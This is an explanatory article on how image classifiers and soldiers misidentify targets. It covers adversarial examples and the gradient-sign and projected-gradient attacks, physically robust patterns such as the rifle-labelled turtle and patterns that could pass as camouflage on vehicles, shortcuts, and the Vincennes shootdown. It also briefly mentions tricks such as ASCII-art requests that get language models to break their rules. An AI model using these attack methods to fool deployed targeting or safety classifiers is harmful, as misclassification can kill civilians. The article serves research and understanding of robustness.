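# Humanlike and Alien Errors: How Machine Classifiers and People Misperceive in Combat

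## What makes an error humanlike, and what makes it alien?

Armed forces use computer programs to recognise objects in images, such as vehicles in satellite pictures, artillery in drone video, or the target in front of a drone in the last seconds of its flight. Soldiers do the same work by eye, and a mistake by either can kill people who threatened nobody. People often worry that the programs' mistakes are stranger than a soldier's, and that this strangeness is dangerous regardless of how many mistakes there are. Judging that worry requires knowing which mistakes people and programs make and how much they overlap.

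The programs are *classifiers*, which assign an input, such as an image, to one of a set of classes. An image enters the classifier as a list of numbers giving the brightness of every pixel in each of three colours. Many layers of arithmetic turn these numbers into a score for each class, and the scores are usually scaled so that they add up to one and can be treated as probabilities. The classifier picks the class with the highest score, even when no class fits. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examines the mistakes of a large classifier on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. One example is a chinchilla, an animal for which ImageNet has no class, with the label "hamster".

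A classifier learns what a hamster looks like from *training data*, images that already carry the right label, rather than from a written description. An automatic procedure adjusts the classifier's arithmetic to reduce a penalty until the right classes get high scores. The penalty for each image is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the score of the correct class. The classifier can come to rely on any pattern in the pixels that lowers this penalty. A pattern that a classifier or a person uses to decide is a *feature*. Ears and muzzles are features, and so is the ground the animal stands on. The military ethicist Shannon French, in *War and Technology*, retells an experiment in which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin trained a classifier on 20 photographs, picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" whenever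 there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

The penalty has another property that matters here. It depends only on *p*, so it takes no account of which wrong class received the rest of the score. A husky with the label "cat" can cost exactly as much as a husky with the label "malamute". Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, treat this as the core of the problem: the penalty gives no push towards mistakes that a person would find sensible. (Classifiers do often mix up classes that look alike, but only because they look alike.)

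The best-known military system of this kind is the Pentagon's Project Maven, founded in 2017, which runs vision models over satellite and drone video. Each potential target appears in a yellow box on the user's screen, and human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the think tank CSIS. The United States used the Maven software to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. In Ukraine, dozens of units fly an autonomous drone called the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, and Russia also has AI-enabled drones, as NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports. Training data for such weapons has itself become valuable. The company Enabled Intelligence plans to train targeting models for drone swarms on half a million hours of footage from the war, according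 to Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. One reason to want real footage is *distribution shift*, a difference between a classifier's training data and the data it processes in use.

In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the US imagery agency NGA lists accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance among the objectives its Maven models have helped with. But accuracy only measures how many images an observer gets right. Two observers can each get 95 images in 100 right and fail on entirely different images, for different reasons.

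### A turtle and a car

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 3D-printed a toy turtle with a colour pattern computed to raise the score for "rifle" in a standard ImageNet classifier. They had picked "rifle" at random. They then photographed the toy 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled 82 of the photographs as a rifle, 16 as some other wrong class, and 2 as a turtle. Without the pattern, it identified the same toy correctly every time. The patterned turtle is an *adversarial example*, an input deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong. A person sees a turtle with odd markings and no rifle, even after looking closely.

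Suppose a radio message warns a lookout at a checkpoint about a white saloon car with a bomb in it. Ten minutes later a white saloon comes round the bend faster than the earlier traffic, sitting low at the back, and does not slow down at the sign. The lookout fires. The car was carrying a family and too much luggage, and its brakes were bad. The lookout saw these details accurately but, because of the warning, took them as signs of an attack. This is a *context-driven error*, which is caused by a plausible but false belief about the situation that shapes how the observer reads the evidence.

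An error is *humanlike* if a competent person with the same input and the same amount of time would often make it too. It is *alien* if such a person would almost never make it and would find it hard to understand even after seeing it. The lookout's error is humanlike and the classifier's is alien.

The answer depends heavily on the conditions in the question. "The same input" means that the person sees only the same grainy crop from a drone camera. "The same time" can be very short. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* reports that a Ukrainian system detects Russian hardware in 2.2 seconds, and a person misses things in two seconds that they would catch in a minute. "Competent" must include knowing the possible answers. When trained annotators worked through 1,500 test images for *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a large majority of their errors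 came from confusing very similar classes or not knowing that a class existed, so those errors are weak evidence about human sight.

Some errors pass only one half of the test and so fall between humanlike and alien. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates classify a Tesla's failure to recognise a white truck against a cloudy sky as "non-human". An attentive driver would seldom make that mistake, but almost anyone who hears "white truck, white cloud" understands it at once, so by this test it is odd without being fully alien.

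The closest thing to a full count of alien errors comes from Vasudevan and colleagues, who had five reviewers examine 676 apparent mistakes by one classifier. The reviewers threw out 298 because the classifier's answer was right or unclear, or because the official label was at fault. They called 40.7% of the remaining 378 mistakes "major", meaning that a person who understands the classes would find the answer obviously wrong. In one major mistake, the classifier labeled a photograph of dough "jigsaw puzzle". The label is obviously wrong, but the pieces of dough are somewhat jigsaw-shaped. "Major" is therefore a broader category than "alien", and the share of the classifier's mistakes that were baffling was probably well below 40%.

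### Cause, content and place

An error can be strange in its *cause*, the feature that misled the person or classifier; in its *content*, how far the wrong label is from the right one; or in its *place*, the cases where it occurs. Errors that are strange in one of these ways but not the others are more common than one might expect.

When the snow classifier labels a husky "wolf", the content of the error is very humanlike, since plenty of people would hesitate between the two animals. But the cause is alien, because no competent person would decide by the snow and ignore the dog. Someone who saw only the label would not suspect that cause. A machine's error can also have a humanlike cause. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed a case in which a classifier labelled a photograph of a desk with a monitor and a mouse on it "desktop computer", though the picture contained no computer. A person who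 glanced at that desk might well have reported one too, since the other objects suggested it.

Content is the easiest of the three to measure, so researchers may be tempted to use it as a stand-in for the others. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates trained a classifier on 37 breeds of cat and dog and tested it on 18,500 photographs from the web. It made 4,280 errors. The researchers called the 2,437 errors that got only the breed wrong human-like, and the 1,843 that confused a cat with a dog non-human. They acknowledge that sorting errors by label misses their cause, such as a reliance on texture where people use shape. They also classed as non-human 220 of the 314 errors on images of skin lesions, because these confused benign with malignant, though they acknowledge that people make some of the same mistakes. For skin lesions, the measure reflects how harmful an error is more than how strange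 it is. In war, too, a harmful error can be mistaken for an alien one. Few labelling errors have worse consequences than confusing a civilian with an attacker, but the lookout did so for reasons that anyone can understand.

Place, meaning which images a program gets wrong, cannot be judged from a single error. A program's mistakes could each look reasonable and still fall on images that people find easy. Researchers test for this with *error consistency*, which measures how much more two observers' errors overlap than their accuracies alone predict. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) found no model that matched people as well as people matched one another.

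When a task has only two possible answers, anyone who errs on a given case gives the same wrong answer, so a comparison of human and machine errors has to rest mostly on which cases each gets wrong. Face matching is such a task, and so is classifying a target as hostile or not. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, in *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, gave people pairs of photographs that two face recognition systems had already judged. People rarely declared two strangers to be the same person, whereas false matches made up 126 of the systems' 363 errors. But on the pairs the systems got wrong, people agreed with one another no better than chance, so many of those pairs were probably hard for anybody.

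An alien error need not result from an attack, though the memorable turtle example can suggest otherwise. French describes a summer camp that used face recognition to pick out photographs of each family's child. Of the six photographs it offered French, four were right, one showed a child who looked nothing like French's, and one showed trees. French calls these "errors that no reasonable person could have made", and nobody had tampered with anything. Attacks can also cause humanlike errors. An inflatable tank meant to fool a classifier would fool many analysts as well, and an enemy who plants the false warning about the white car has produced a humanlike error deliberately. People also make alien errors, though rarely. "Machine error" and "alien error" are therefore different categories, and an argument about the danger of strange errors needs to show that military classifiers make many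 of them outside the laboratory.

### The argument from safeguards

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make the argument in general terms in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025). They write that societies have built safeguards around the mistakes people commonly make. Casinos rotate their dealers because long repetition leads to errors, and hospital staff write on the limb before surgery and count the instruments. Such measures work because human mistakes follow familiar patterns: they occur at the edge of a person's knowledge, cluster together, increase with tiredness, and often come with an admission of ignorance. Schneier and Sanders argue that the mistakes of large language models, programs that produce text, follow none of these patterns. They occur at seemingly random times, on easy topics as well as hard ones, and the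 wrong answers sound as confident as the right ones. Safeguards that rely on signs of fatigue or doubt therefore don't work on these mistakes. Schneier and Sanders see a choice between making the machines err in more humanlike ways and inventing new safeguards, such as asking a program the same question many times in different words, which a person would not tolerate.

Their essay illustrates this randomness with examples but does not measure it, and it concerns the language models of early 2025, so it applies to image classifiers only by analogy. It also concedes that some of the models' weaknesses are humanlike. Language models are sensitive to the wording of a question, but so are people who answer opinion polls. Some of the tricks that make a model break its rules resemble ordinary confidence tricks, while others, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of typed symbols,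 would not fool a person. And "seemingly random" may describe what the observer knows more than how the machine behaves. The wolf classifier's errors would look random to anyone who studied only the animals, even though they depended in a regular way on the snow.

French applies the argument to the military. People grasp kinds of things, so a child who knows turtles from cartoons can recognise a live one. Classifiers detect patterns in data, a way of dividing up the world that French calls "profoundly alien to us", and the turtle labelled a rifle is a main example. French infers that a machine's errors *may* be harder to guard against than familiar human failings. War should make this worse, since conditions keep changing and an enemy will look for inputs that mislead the system. French adds that the kinds of errors a system makes matter morally, as well as their number, so it would be wrong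 to use a triage program that made fewer mistakes than medics but consistently underrated the chances of one sex or race.

That last point is sound, but people also have the bias used as the example, so it supports paying attention to kinds of error in general, not to alien errors in particular. The inference about guarding matters most, but French offers it as a possibility, with little direct evidence.

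One of French's own stories complicates this. In Somalia in 1992, the US Marine colonel Michael Campbell had orders to destroy three enemy tanks on the edge of a poor civilian community. As the Americans came into range, the turrets swung towards them, and Campbell's subordinates asked for permission to fire. Campbell hesitated. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out. The crews had abandoned the tanks in the night. French asks how much harder it would have been to hold back if an AI system had firmly identified the tanks as urgent targets. The concern is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But a classifier that labelled those objects "tank" would have been right. The danger came from the Americans' false belief about who was inside, and the correct label would have strengthened that belief.

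The remaining question is whether strangeness makes machine errors harder to foresee, explain and guard against, and the answer may differ for each. Foreseeing errors depends mostly on knowing where they will occur, because a commander wants to know in advance which scenes the system will misread. Explaining them depends on finding the cause, and an investigator who has only the label "wolf" will not think of snow. Strange content could even make errors easier to guard against. An analyst who sees a yellow box marked "rifle" around a turtle can reject it immediately, if there is time to look. But a box marked "hostile vehicle" around a white saloon car may get past an analyst who has heard the same warning as the lookout.

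## How can a classifier be misled by something no person would notice?

The toy turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle had markings that anyone could see. But an attacker who can edit the image file can change the classifier's answer with an alteration too faint for a person to notice. We can see how this can happen in the simplest kind of classifier, which takes only ordinary arithmetic to follow.

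### Small changes that add up

A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high consists of 3,072 numbers, three per pixel, each between 0 and 1. A *linear classifier* multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In a hypothetical classifier whose weights are all either +0.05 or −0.05, a positive total means "tank" and a negative total means "truck". The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the total *s* into a confidence in "tank". In this example, the picture's total is 2.94, which gives a confidence of 95%.

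The attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε, the *perturbation size*. Let ε be 8/255. Image files usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so this allows eight steps up or down, which is hard to see in most photographs. The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by ε and raises every value that has a negative weight by ε. Each change lowers the total by only 0.05 × 8/255, or about 0.0016, but the 3,072 changes together lower it by about 4.8, to −1.88. The confidence in "tank" drops from 95% to about 13%.

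If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, the picture changes by just as much, but most of the effects on the total cancel out. The total typically moves by 0.05 × 8/255 × √3,072, or about 0.09, and the confidence stays within about half a percentage point of 95%. Grain from a cheap camera seldom has the same effect as an attack because it would have to match the signs of thousands of weights by chance.

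Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalized this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a picture has *n* pixel values, the weights have average size *m*, and each value can change by at most ε, the worst change moves the total by ε*mn*. A random change moves it by roughly ε*m*√*n*, so the worst change has about √*n* times the effect, which is 55 times for the small picture and nearly 390 times for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. They also tried the attack on a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With a much larger ε of 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though people can still easily read digits altered that much.

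The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula for the change an attacker needs to reverse the total exactly. Each value moves against the sign of its weight by twice the total, divided by the sum of the weights' sizes. Half that change brings the total to zero. In the example, half is 2.94/153.6, or 4.9 steps out of 255, so an attacker allowed eight steps can push the total past zero.

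### The general attack

Modern classifiers are *neural networks*, whose layers are not linear overall, so they have no single list of weights from which to read off the right direction for each pixel. The attacker calculates it instead. Training uses the *gradient*, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the penalty for a wrong answer. The same calculation can give the effect of a small change in each pixel. For an image *x* with the correct label *y*, a classifier *f* and a penalty *L* (also called the loss), the attack looks for the alteration δ that solves

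maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*,

with all values staying between 0 and 1. Training changes the classifier to lower the penalty, and an attack changes the image to raise it.

Goodfellow and colleagues approximated the solution in one step by changing every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raised the penalty, so δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*). For the linear classifier, this gives exactly the attack in the example. On a large ImageNet network, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label it gave a photograph. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and keeping every pixel's total change within ε. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made this method, *projected gradient descent*, a standard test. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label can instead minimise the penalty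 for that label.

The calculation requires access to the network's weights, which an enemy may not have. But adversarial examples often *transfer*, meaning they also work on other networks. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, attacked one network at ε = 8/255 and tested the altered images on a newly trained network of the same design. The new network gave the attacker's chosen wrong label 52.1% of the time.

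The linear argument proves that even a simple classifier can fail in this way, but it is weaker at explaining why neural networks do. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that networks were vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around any image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by tracing how a network's output changes between an image and its altered version. The output was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions, the opposite of what the linear account predicts.

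### Do adversarial examples leave the world of natural images?

Almost any random setting of 3,072 pixel values looks like television static. Natural images occupy a tiny region of the possible inputs, called the *data manifold*, and an input outside it is *off-manifold*. One popular explanation in the late 2010s was that classifiers work on the manifold, where all their training images lie, and fail as soon as an attacker moves an input off it.

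Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this on images for which they knew the manifold exactly. They produced pictures of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, then shifted, slanted, resized and rotated them at random. This let them search for the genuine letter nearest to any altered picture. After an ordinary attack, the nearest was almost always the original picture, so the attack had left the manifold nearly at a right angle. This supports the explanation. But they then confined attacks to the manifold, allowing only changes that produced another genuine letter, such as a different slant or size. These attacks were harder to find, but they also worked. On handwritten characters, for which they had to approximate the manifold, one such change removed the tail of an 8.

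As more training data reduced the classifiers' errors on ordinary test images, attacks on the manifold also succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes found by deliberate search. Collecting more photographs should therefore help against on-manifold attacks but may do little about invisible alterations.

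Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed an explanation for why classifiers are so sensitive to changes that never occur in their training images. During training, they suggested, the boundary between two classes first settles very close to the whole manifold of natural images, then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on its correct side. The nearest boundary is therefore a short distance off the manifold, even when the nearest image of the other class is very different. They split an attack that changed a classifier's label from "plane" to "ship" into a part along the manifold and a part off it. The part along the manifold turned the grass under the plane blue, like the sea, as a person might, but in their examples such parts hardly affected the scores. The part off the manifold looked like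 noise and caused nearly all of the change in the scores.

Shamir and colleagues thought that training creates this steepness off the manifold because it makes the images easier to sort. Later theory for small networks suggests that the steepness is instead left over from before training. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that when the training data fill only a flat slice of the possible inputs, the trained network has large gradients at right angles to that slice. According to *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023), those gradients hardly change from their random starting values. The training images don't vary in those directions, so training doesn't correct the gradients.

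Compressing images to remove the unused directions does not make classifiers as robust as expected in practice, which suggests that sensitivity to those directions is not the full explanation. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) notes this shortfall and argues that sensitivity to these off-manifold directions makes classifiers vulnerable when the classes also overlap along the manifold.

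### Are the invisible patterns real?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known explanation from this period. It argues that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the right label, though people cannot perceive them. A classifier trained only to be accurate will use these patterns, and an attacker can then reverse them without changing anything a person would notice.

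Their definitions use two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f*(*x*) is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is *robustly* useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robustly useful. Fur, ears and wheels are mostly robust features, but ordinary training does not favour them over an equally predictive pattern that a brightness change of eight steps can reverse.

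The evidence came from an experiment on CIFAR-10, a public collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues picked a different class, altered the image slightly until a trained classifier assigned it to that class, and stored it under the new label. To a person, the whole new collection looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as frogs, for example. The researchers then trained a new classifier only on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

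With the new classes picked at random, the new classifier got 63.3% of the ordinary photographs right. Guessing would have given 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on what dogs look like would, for example, label every dog a frog. The new classifier still got 43.7% right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%. The alterations must therefore have contained information that also holds for unaltered photographs.

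The lower score, from the fixed-label collection, is the better evidence. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the attacks had also added faint traces of visible features, which the new classifier could learn from. Goh trained a linear classifier using only robust features, and it reached 23.5% on the random-label collection, so part of the 63.3% may come from such traces. On the fixed-label collection the same method gave 6.81%, below chance, so these traces are unlikely to explain the lower score.

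Nakkiran showed that other adversarial examples contain no such information. Nakkiran altered each image so that it fooled one network while ten similar networks still labeled it correctly. These alterations worked on the target network 98.6% of the time but on a new network only 0.8% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-label experiment with them, accuracy on ordinary photographs was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for a standard attack. Nakkiran called these examples "bugs", meaning accidents of one trained network. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed to explain every adversarial example.

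Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network and measured how much attacks on the original changed the copies' answers. At ε = 1/255, about 64% of successful attacks had almost no effect on the copies, which suggests that they exploited bugs. At ε = 8/255, only 0.2% had so little effect. The smallest alterations thus tend to exploit the quirks of a single network, while slightly larger ones exploit patterns that other networks have also learned.

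The off-manifold and predictive-feature explanations may largely describe the same thing. Shamir and colleagues suggest that the directions off the manifold correspond to the features that people fail to notice. They also interpret the relabelling experiment geometrically. With two classes, the attack moves images of one class slightly off the manifold on one side and images of the other class slightly off it on the opposite side. A network trained on these images with their new labels ends up with nearly the same boundary as the original network. On this reading, the result can be explained without a special set of invisible features, although Shamir and colleagues add that the two accounts need not conflict.

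Newer work examines how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons, which is called *superposition*, but the features then overlap, and activating one disturbs others. An attacker can add a little of many irrelevant features whose side effects all push towards the wrong class, which would explain why the alteration looks like noise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) treats this as at least one cause and possibly the main one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this to the older idea of non-robust features. Networks trained on adversarial examples drop those features, so they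 have fewer to store and need less overlap. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), it is still unknown whether reducing the overlap in a network of fixed size would make it more robust without making it less accurate.

### Counting the images that a classifier accepts

A classifier's errors may also come from how many inputs it accepts as members of a class. In an early geometric argument, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proved that, on one artificial dataset, any classifier with even a very low error rate has errors close to most inputs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) extended the geometric approach to real networks in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They see no consensus yet on why adversarial examples occur, and propose that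 networks accept far too many inputs as members of a class.

They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class *c* as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to *c* with high confidence:

{*x* ∈ [0,1]^*D* : *p*(*c* | *x*) > 0.9}.

Here *D* is the number of pixel values and *p*(*c* | *x*) is the network's score for the class. The set for "cat" includes photographs of cats and any other image that scores above 0.9. To sample from it, Salvatore and colleagues start with random static and change the pixels step by step, keeping every value between 0 and 1, until the "cat" score passes 0.9.

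They then measure how many directions the samples spread in, mainly using the *participation ratio*, (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ², where each λⱼ is the variance of the samples along one of *D* perpendicular directions. The ratio equals 1 if the samples vary along a single line and *D* if they vary equally in every direction. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network that classified 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, and about 10 for the natural photographs in each class. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

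Results were similar for larger images. A standard ImageNet network had a ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with roughly 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions, exceeded 135,000. CLIP's ratio was about the same whether the description was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters. The samples all look like static to a person.

Why should this make a network fragile? Salvatore and colleagues offer a simplified model in which the set of accepted inputs is an ellipsoid with *d* dimensions, placed at random among images with *D* pixel values. The average squared distance from a random image to it is roughly

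(*D* − *d*)/6 + max(0, √(*d*/6) − *R*)²,

where *R* is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term counts the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term applies when the ellipsoid is too narrow to reach the image in the directions it does have. For a set with few dimensions the squared distance is about 500, nearly the same as the 512 between two random images. For a set with all 3,072 dimensions, Salvatore and colleagues put it at about 50. (With the radii they use, the formula itself gives about 11. It treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, which may account for the gap.)

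The toy model shows a trend, but it does not prove that high dimension causes adversarial examples. Dimension alone is not enough even within the formula, because an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions but tiny radii is still at a squared distance of about 512. The model's distances are also too large. An attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255 covers a squared distance of only about 3, so it could not reach a set at 50, or even 11. And no one knows whether the real sets resemble ellipsoids.

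Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks that differed in *robust accuracy*, the share of test images a classifier still gets right when an attacker may alter them within a set limit. The more robust networks had perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions, down to about 250 for the best, and the squared distance from random static to these manifolds rose from nearly zero to about 600. In a few classes where the dimension was lowest, samples from the manifolds began to look like real members of the class. One robust network produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, but a network with a robust accuracy of 43% still produced only static.

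This is good evidence that robustness and dimension are correlated. It is weaker evidence that one causes the other, because nobody trained these networks specifically to have fewer dimensions, and training for robustness changes much else about them. The two tests are also not fully independent. Each sample begins as random static, which already varies in every direction. If a tiny change is enough to make a network confident, its samples will still be nearly random, and the measured dimension will be high for that reason alone.

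The human side of the comparison is even rougher, because Salvatore and colleagues compare the network's set with natural photographs, not with all the images that people would confidently call a cat, such as drawings, cartoons and blurred or grainy pictures. People still see a cat in a photograph with faint grain in any pixel, so the human set also extends a little way in every direction. But people, unlike the network, do not confidently identify cats in pure static, and this difference gives an attacker many ways to mislead the network.

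### Errors that need no attacker

Static and carefully computed grain rarely appear in front of a military camera by chance. In the linear example, random changes of eight brightness steps hardly moved the score, so errors caused by invisible changes mostly require an attacker. Without an attacker, alien errors usually come from features that people can see but would ignore, such as the snow behind the husky.

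Such *shortcuts* arise for the same reason as the invisible patterns, which is that training favors any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person would use it. Suppose that a training set has 1,000 pictures of tanks, 950 of them on open ground, and 1,000 pictures of trucks, 950 of them on roads. A classifier that uses only the ground gets 95% right. If the test pictures come from the same source, it gets 95% of those right too, so the score does not reveal the problem. But when a column of tanks drives down a road, the classifier labels every one a truck. A person would barely register this distribution shift, because the tanks look the same and the ground under them is irrelevant to what they are.

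Texture can also mislead a classifier. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported this bias in convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common kind of image classifier. A network with this bias would tend to label a picture of a cat's outline with an elephant's skin as an elephant. They also found that greater reliance on shape improved accuracy and robustness. On a battlefield, mud, snow, netting and fresh paint all change a vehicle's surface but leave its outline mostly intact, so someone who knows the vehicle by its shape has an advantage over a classifier that learned its usual surface.

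The third common shortcut is a familiar pose. People usually photograph vehicles upright, from the side or the front, and near the middle of the frame, so a classifier can learn what a tank looks like from those angles without learning much about the object. Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2019), in *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, fooled networks by turning and shifting pictures. Similarly, an unusual slant was enough to cause errors in the on-manifold letters of Stutz and colleagues. In both studies, someone searched for angles that caused errors, but a tank lying on its side in a ditch could present such an angle by chance.

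These errors are easier to understand than those caused by invisible changes to an image. A person who learns that the classifier relied on the road will see why it made the mistake, even though the mistake still seems absurd. These errors are also easier to find, because an evaluator who thinks of roads as a possible cause can test photographs of tanks on roads, whereas no one can test every faint change to an image.

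### Paint, print and changing angles

An attacker on a battlefield can rarely edit the enemy's image files, so the alteration usually has to go on the object, where a camera records it from a distance and angle the attacker does not control. This defeats the simplest attacks. In the linear example, the attacker matched each of 3,072 changes to the sign of its weight. If neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, a camera movement that shifts the pattern by one pixel destroys the match. The effect on the score then falls from 4.8 to about 0.09, roughly what random changes would produce.

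Small shifts affect real networks less, partly because the networks train on shifted pictures, and this helps the attacker. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial examples made at ε = 16/255. Ordinary examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of those that exploited the quirks of one network went back to the correct label. However, the network had trained on these same kinds of change, and printing, sunlight and distance also alter images in other ways.

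To handle changing views, Athalye and colleagues maximised the average score for "rifle" over many simulated views of the turtle, rather than the score in one picture. The views varied in angle, distance and lighting, so the pattern could not depend on any exact arrangement of pixels. Such a pattern usually has to be stronger than one for a single image file. It also covers only the object, so fewer altered pixels have to produce the same effect. An attacker cannot change the background, such as the sky behind a vehicle.

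The limit ε therefore matters much less outside a computer. The attacker's constraints are the area available, the accuracy of the printing or painting, and how odd the result may look. The pattern can be visible as long as the people who see it have no reason to care. On a military vehicle, they could easily take it for camouflage.

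## How do people in combat come to see what is not there?

Soldiers almost always have some idea of what a target is before they look at it, usually from briefings, warnings and the last few minutes of fighting. Most of the time this expectation helps, because the evidence alone is thin. But a false expectation can outweigh evidence that the soldier has read correctly, or change how the soldier reads the evidence.

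### Sound reasoning from a false belief

Suppose a warship's crew is 90% sure that an approaching aircraft is hostile and thinks that it is otherwise an airliner. The radar then shows the aircraft climbing. Airliners in this position climb three times as often as attackers do, say 60% of the time against 20%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

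P(hostile | climbing) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.24 = 75%.

The calculation is easier in odds. The crew starts at 9 to 1 for "hostile", the climb favours "airliner" by 3 to 1, and the crew ends at 3 to 1 for "hostile", or 75%. It has weighed the climb correctly and is still fairly sure that the aircraft is an attacker. If the crew thinks that shooting down an airliner and letting an attacker through would be equally bad, any probability of "hostile" above 50% favours firing. A crew that started at 50% would have dropped to 25% on the same evidence and held its fire.

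More evidence would eventually correct the mistake. A second independent cue of the same strength would lower the first crew's estimated probability of "attacker" to 50%, and a third would lower it to 25%. But this takes time, and it only works if the crew reads each cue correctly. If someone reports the climb as a dive, and dives favour "attacker" by 3 to 1, the odds rise to 27 to 1, or 96%. If three colleagues then repeat the report and the captain counts all four as separate observations, that one misreading raises the odds to 729 to 1.

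Expectation can cause such misreadings even when nobody is in danger. Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed playing cards to 28 students for fractions of a second. They lengthened the exposure until the students named each card correctly. Some cards had the wrong colour, such as a black three of hearts. The students needed about 28 milliseconds on average for ordinary cards and 114 for the altered ones. At shorter exposures, nearly all of them confidently mistook at least one altered card for an ordinary one. A few said a red six of spades looked purple or brown, which suggests that expectation had affected what they saw as well as what they guessed.

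### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, and his report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), compares what the crew remembered with what the ship's computers recorded.

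The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and Iranian fighters had taken off during a sea battle in the same waters in April. The new aircraft was flying straight towards the ship. It had left 27 minutes late, so it did not match the airline timetable the crew had.

The first cue the crew misread was a radio code. Aircraft answer a radar's challenge with a coded signal, and only military aircraft send the type called Mode II. Flight 655 never sent one, but the sailor in charge of identification saw a Mode II code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14s. According to Fogarty, the sailor had selected the airliner as it left the airfield, and the equipment kept checking for replies from that spot for about 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions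 that day could have allowed a reply from a military aircraft on the ground to reach the ship. So the code was probably genuine but came from a different aircraft. The sailor announced a possible F-14, and someone labelled the aircraft "F-14" on the ship's large display.

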